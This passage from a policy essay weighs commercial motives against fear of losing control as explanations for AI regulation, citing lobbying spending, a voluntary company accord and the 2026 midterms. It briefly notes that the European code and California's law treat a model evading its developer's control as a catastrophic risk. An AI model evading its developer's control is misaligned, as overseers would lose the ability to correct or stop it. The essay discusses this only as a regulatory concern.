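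Chen favors a commercial explanation: large companies use fear to write rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't. He cites an estimated $1.2 billion in AI lobbying in 2026 and reports that 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to pass safety and transparency rules without shielding the leading companies from competition. The attorneys general have some basis for worry, since Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the head of the task force may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards.

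Commercial interest would explain the accord well, because the companies got a good deal of credit for promises that nobody can enforce. It would explain Amodei's legislative proposals less well, because a company that mainly wanted protection would ask Congress to override state laws and limit its liability, and he opposes both. The training delay is ambiguous, since a company might readily accept a six-week delay to gain a reputation for caution.

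Some provisions are hard to explain without concern about losing control of AI. The European code lists loss of control as one of its four risks, and California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. Anger about electricity prices doesn't explain either of these, or a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The shared aim of avoiding extinction may have contributed to these provisions, though people can also fear losing control of an AI that would kill far fewer than everyone.

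Elections affect which of these ideas can pass. Five weeks before the midterms, the companies signed the voluntary accord, which let Trump show concern about AI without regulating it. Democrats then won both houses of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Any such bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.
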